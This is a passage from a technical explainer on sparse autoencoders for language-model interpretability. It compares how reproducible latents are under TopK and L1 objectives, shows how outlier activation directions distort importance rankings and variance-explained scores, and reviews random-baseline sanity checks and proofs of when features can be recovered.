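| (0.28, 0.96, 0) and (0.28, −0.96, 0) | 25 and 25 | 50 | 625 |
| (0.28, 0, 0.96) and (0.28, 0, −0.96) | 25 and 25 | 50 | 625 |

In each pair, the sideways parts cancel. A direction from the first pair has a similarity of only 0.08 with one from the second, so two runs that learned different pairs would share neither latent. With k of 2 or more, every row has zero error and fits the budget, so the TopK objective doesn't favour any of them. Delisle and Tan prove that an isolated signal of this kind has infinitely many exact TopK solutions. An L1 penalty favours the aligned latent because its penalty is smaller, just as 5c had a smaller penalty than 3a + 4b in the earlier example.

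The last column shows why such latents look important. Zeroing one latent of a pair does more harm than removing the whole vector, because nothing then cancels the other latent's sideways part. As a check, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution, leaving the outlier direction intact. In four models, this reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole latent. They call these partly aligned latents tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the live latents, and at most 2.6% of the tiles had a match in another run.

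The size of the effect depends on how importance is measured. Zeroing a latent gives it an unnatural value on tokens where it is normally active. When nonzero activations were instead replaced with other nonzero values of the same latent, the top 50 latents in GPT-2 had a sharing rate of 83%. The rate in Pythia-1.4B was still 27.5%, so zeroing cannot fully explain the effect.

### Agreement by objective

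Delisle and Tan compared objectives by training five SAEs per setting on the residual streams of eight models, with average L0 between 58 and 65. The table gives the percentage of latents shared between two runs.

| Model | Variance on the outlier direction | TopK, top 50 | BatchTopK, top 50 | ReLU with L1, top 50 | TopK, all latents | ReLU with L1, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.4 | 32.3 | 96.7 | 49.9 | 71.0 |
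| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.8 | 15.9 | 99.1 | 46.5 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 60.4 | 58.6 | 98.9 | 66.8 | 80.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 9.2 | 15.7 | 97.8 | 62.8 | 83.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 8.8 | 17.9 | 95.9 | 62.4 | 83.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9.3 | 14.6 | 96.8 | 49.3 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 82.4 | 78.7 | 98.1 | 58.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 83.7 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 58.1 | 74.3 |

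ReLU with L1 has higher agreement than TopK in every row, both for the top 50 latents and for the whole dictionary. The outlier direction explains why TopK's agreement is so low on the top 50, but probably not why it is lower overall. In the Gemma models, where the outliers matter least, TopK's most important latents are mostly reproducible, but its agreement across the whole dictionary is still about 16 points lower than that of ReLU with L1.

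The collapse is smaller in Llama than expected from its variance share, because its outliers occur almost entirely at the beginning-of-text token. Its tiles are therefore active almost nowhere else, and fewer of them reach the top of the ranking.

In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, JumpReLU SAEs gave results similar to BatchTopK SAEs, while Gated SAEs ranged from 11% for the top 50 in GPT-2 to 99% in Llama. A Gated SAE's penalty does little to break ties because it does not act on the scales and biases that set a latent's value. Adding an L1 penalty on the activations raised the GPT-2 figure to 98%. With a smaller penalty, updating only the scales and biases gave 89%, and updating only the shared encoder gave 10%.

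### Adding an L1 term to TopK

In the cleanest test of this explanation, Delisle and Tan added an L1 term with a coefficient of 0.3 to the TopK loss on GPT-2 and kept everything else the same. Sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5 and reconstruction did not get worse. A weak preference between solutions with almost the same error was enough to make the runs agree.

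With L1, the number of partly aligned latents rose from about 65 to 1,307 per run, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. This fits poorly with the idea that L1 just replaced the tiles with one aligned latent, which should have made partly aligned latents rare. Far more of them also matched across runs. The outlier direction that they all partly share doesn't fully explain the matches, because the average similarity still rose from 0.165 to 0.831 when the researchers removed that direction from both members of each matched pair.

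Another experiment pointed one latent's decoder direction along the outlier direction before ordinary TopK training. Top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 68%, and the typical number of tiles fell from 65 to one. But the error outside the outlier direction rose from 0.149 to 0.165, and the number of live latents fell by about a quarter. The choice between tiles and a single latent therefore involves a tradeoff in a real training run, although it doesn't in the isolated case that the proof covers.

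A strong enough penalty can also make two runs agree on a poor dictionary. In the Pythia-1.4B sweep mentioned earlier, the largest coefficient left only about 8 latents active per token and gave the highest sharing across the whole dictionary, at 92.8%, against 62.5% without a penalty. But that SAE failed to explain 54% of the variance outside the outlier direction.

### What variance explained leaves out

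Massive activations distort the reconstruction score as well. Let w be the share of variance on the outlier direction. The fraction of variance unexplained then splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outlier}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the outlier direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only 0.112% of the variance lies outside this direction, and the SAEs Delisle and Tan trained missed 33% of it. Multiplying the two gives an overall FVU of 0.037%. These SAEs therefore explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance outside the outlier direction.

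How much this affects a published dictionary depends on preprocessing. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside the outlier direction is typically 2–5% higher than the overall error. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the overall error. For Qwen-Scope, it is 99 times the overall error on unfiltered activations, but nearly equal to it after removing vectors with extreme norms, which the Qwen Team also excluded from training.

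### Removing the outlier direction first

Delisle and Tan propose subtracting each vector's component along the outlier direction, training the SAE on what remains, and adding the component back to the reconstruction so that the subject model still gets the signal it relies on. In the models where the most important latents had been the least reproducible, the proportion of the top 50 latents that were shared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

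Removing the outlier direction also improved reconstruction. On GPT-2's outlier tokens, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions with some alignment to the outlier, and removing the direction frees those latents to represent other things. The error on the remaining variance fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. The method stores one extra number per token, but nearly all of the gain in Qwen remained when the researchers reduced k to 63 to compensate.

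Retraining is not always necessary. Leaving partly aligned latents out of the importance ranking gave a top 50 with 77.5–96% sharing, without changing the dictionary. On GPT-2, ignoring each text's first position when measuring damage raised sharing from 5.5% to 70%.

The remedy changes which latents rank highest far more than it changes the dictionary as a whole. Afterwards, TopK SAEs shared 44–68% of all latents, slightly less than before in GPT-2 and the three Pythia models from 160M upwards. The SAEs also still missed 11–28% of the variance outside the outlier direction. L1 SAEs still shared more of their latents, 73–87% after the same treatment, so removing one dominant direction does not make TopK and L1 equally reproducible.

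### Partly random dictionaries

Reproducible latents could still be the wrong ones, so researchers also test what the latents do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measures how well SAEs score on such tests when training cannot learn parts of them. Its frozen-decoder SAEs keep their random decoder directions throughout training, and its frozen-encoder SAEs keep their random encoder rows. In its soft-frozen SAEs, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

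These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Classification with one latent | Classification with five latents | Editing one fact (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
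| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The paper suggests that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. TopK SAEs showed the same pattern.

Over all models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better than the baselines in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent classification and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three seeds per setting. The paper therefore goes too far in saying that the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline matches them on everything, either. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder does best at one-latent classification and the soft-frozen decoder at editing.

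The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would still get about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, while the fully trained version scored 0.527. Near-equal editing scores are therefore weak evidence about the latents.

The soft-frozen SAE scores well above that floor, but its decoder is not entirely random, because training can still move each direction partway toward a feature. A decoder direction that starts out perpendicular to a feature can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with the feature. Its encoder row is free to learn the feature exactly. By the paper's calculation, a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature. This rules out full alignment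 but still allows a useful partial alignment.

If two latents from different seeds each kept a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their own starting points and moved towards the same feature, their similarity to each other would be only about 0.36. Latents that match at 0.7 or more must usually have moved further from their starting points, so the many matches Delisle and Tan found are evidence that training learns directions from the data.

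One objection to the random baselines is that several latents may represent a concept together, so testing latents one at a time could miss it. The paper answers this with its five-latent test, in which trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3–8%. It presents its results as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three baselines alongside it.

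### When training provably recovers the features

However, some researchers have proved that the features can be recovered. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) first ask when the data alone determine the features. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths. Under certain conditions, any two such descriptions of the same data must use nearly the same directions, except that one may split a feature into several.

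Their second theorem shows that a particular training algorithm finds every feature within a constant number of steps, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The algorithm gives every latent the same fixed negative bias, ties the encoder to the decoder, uses a smoothed ReLU, and makes each latent's output so small that the latents do not affect one another. It uses neither an L1 penalty nor TopK.

Because the latents do not interact, many of them can learn the same feature, and the proof requires a very large number of latents. If each vector contains three equally strong features and each latent is active on 1% of inputs, the bound is about a million latents per feature. In simulations where the latents did interact, about three per feature were enough.

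Language-model activations fail some of the conditions and leave others open:

| Condition | Residual-stream activations |
|---|---|
| The number of features per vector stays small however many features exist | Unknown; one estimate for a Gemma 2 2B layer is over 200 |
| Among inputs with one feature, far fewer than 1 in √n contain any given other feature | Fails whenever one feature implies another |
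| Feature directions are nearly perpendicular | Hard to check without knowing the features |
| No feature is much rarer than the most common one (training theorem only) | Doubtful; some latents are active on over 1% of tokens and others on fewer than one in 100,000 |
| Feature directions are random (training theorem only) | Unlikely if related concepts have similar directions |

The second condition is the most clearly violated. In the earlier absorption example, "starts with S" accompanies "short" 100% of the time. Unrelated features can also violate the condition if they are common. With a million features, the limit is 0.1%, so a feature present on 1% of all tokens exceeds it even without any correlation. In simulations with 256 features, Chen, Sheen and colleagues saw recovery drop sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit of about 6%.

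The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an SAE that breaks them will not necessarily fail. A more flexible method for real models adjusts each latent's bias to move its activation frequency towards a target, with different targets for different groups of latents. On MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method reconstructed about as well as TopK. TopK SAEs agreed least between runs, and L1 SAEs agreed more than the new method in three of four comparisons.

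Uneven feature frequencies can greatly reduce the share of features an SAE recovers, even in simple synthetic data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built vectors from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct L0 and number of latents. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. When frequencies varied by a factor of about 20,000, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance.
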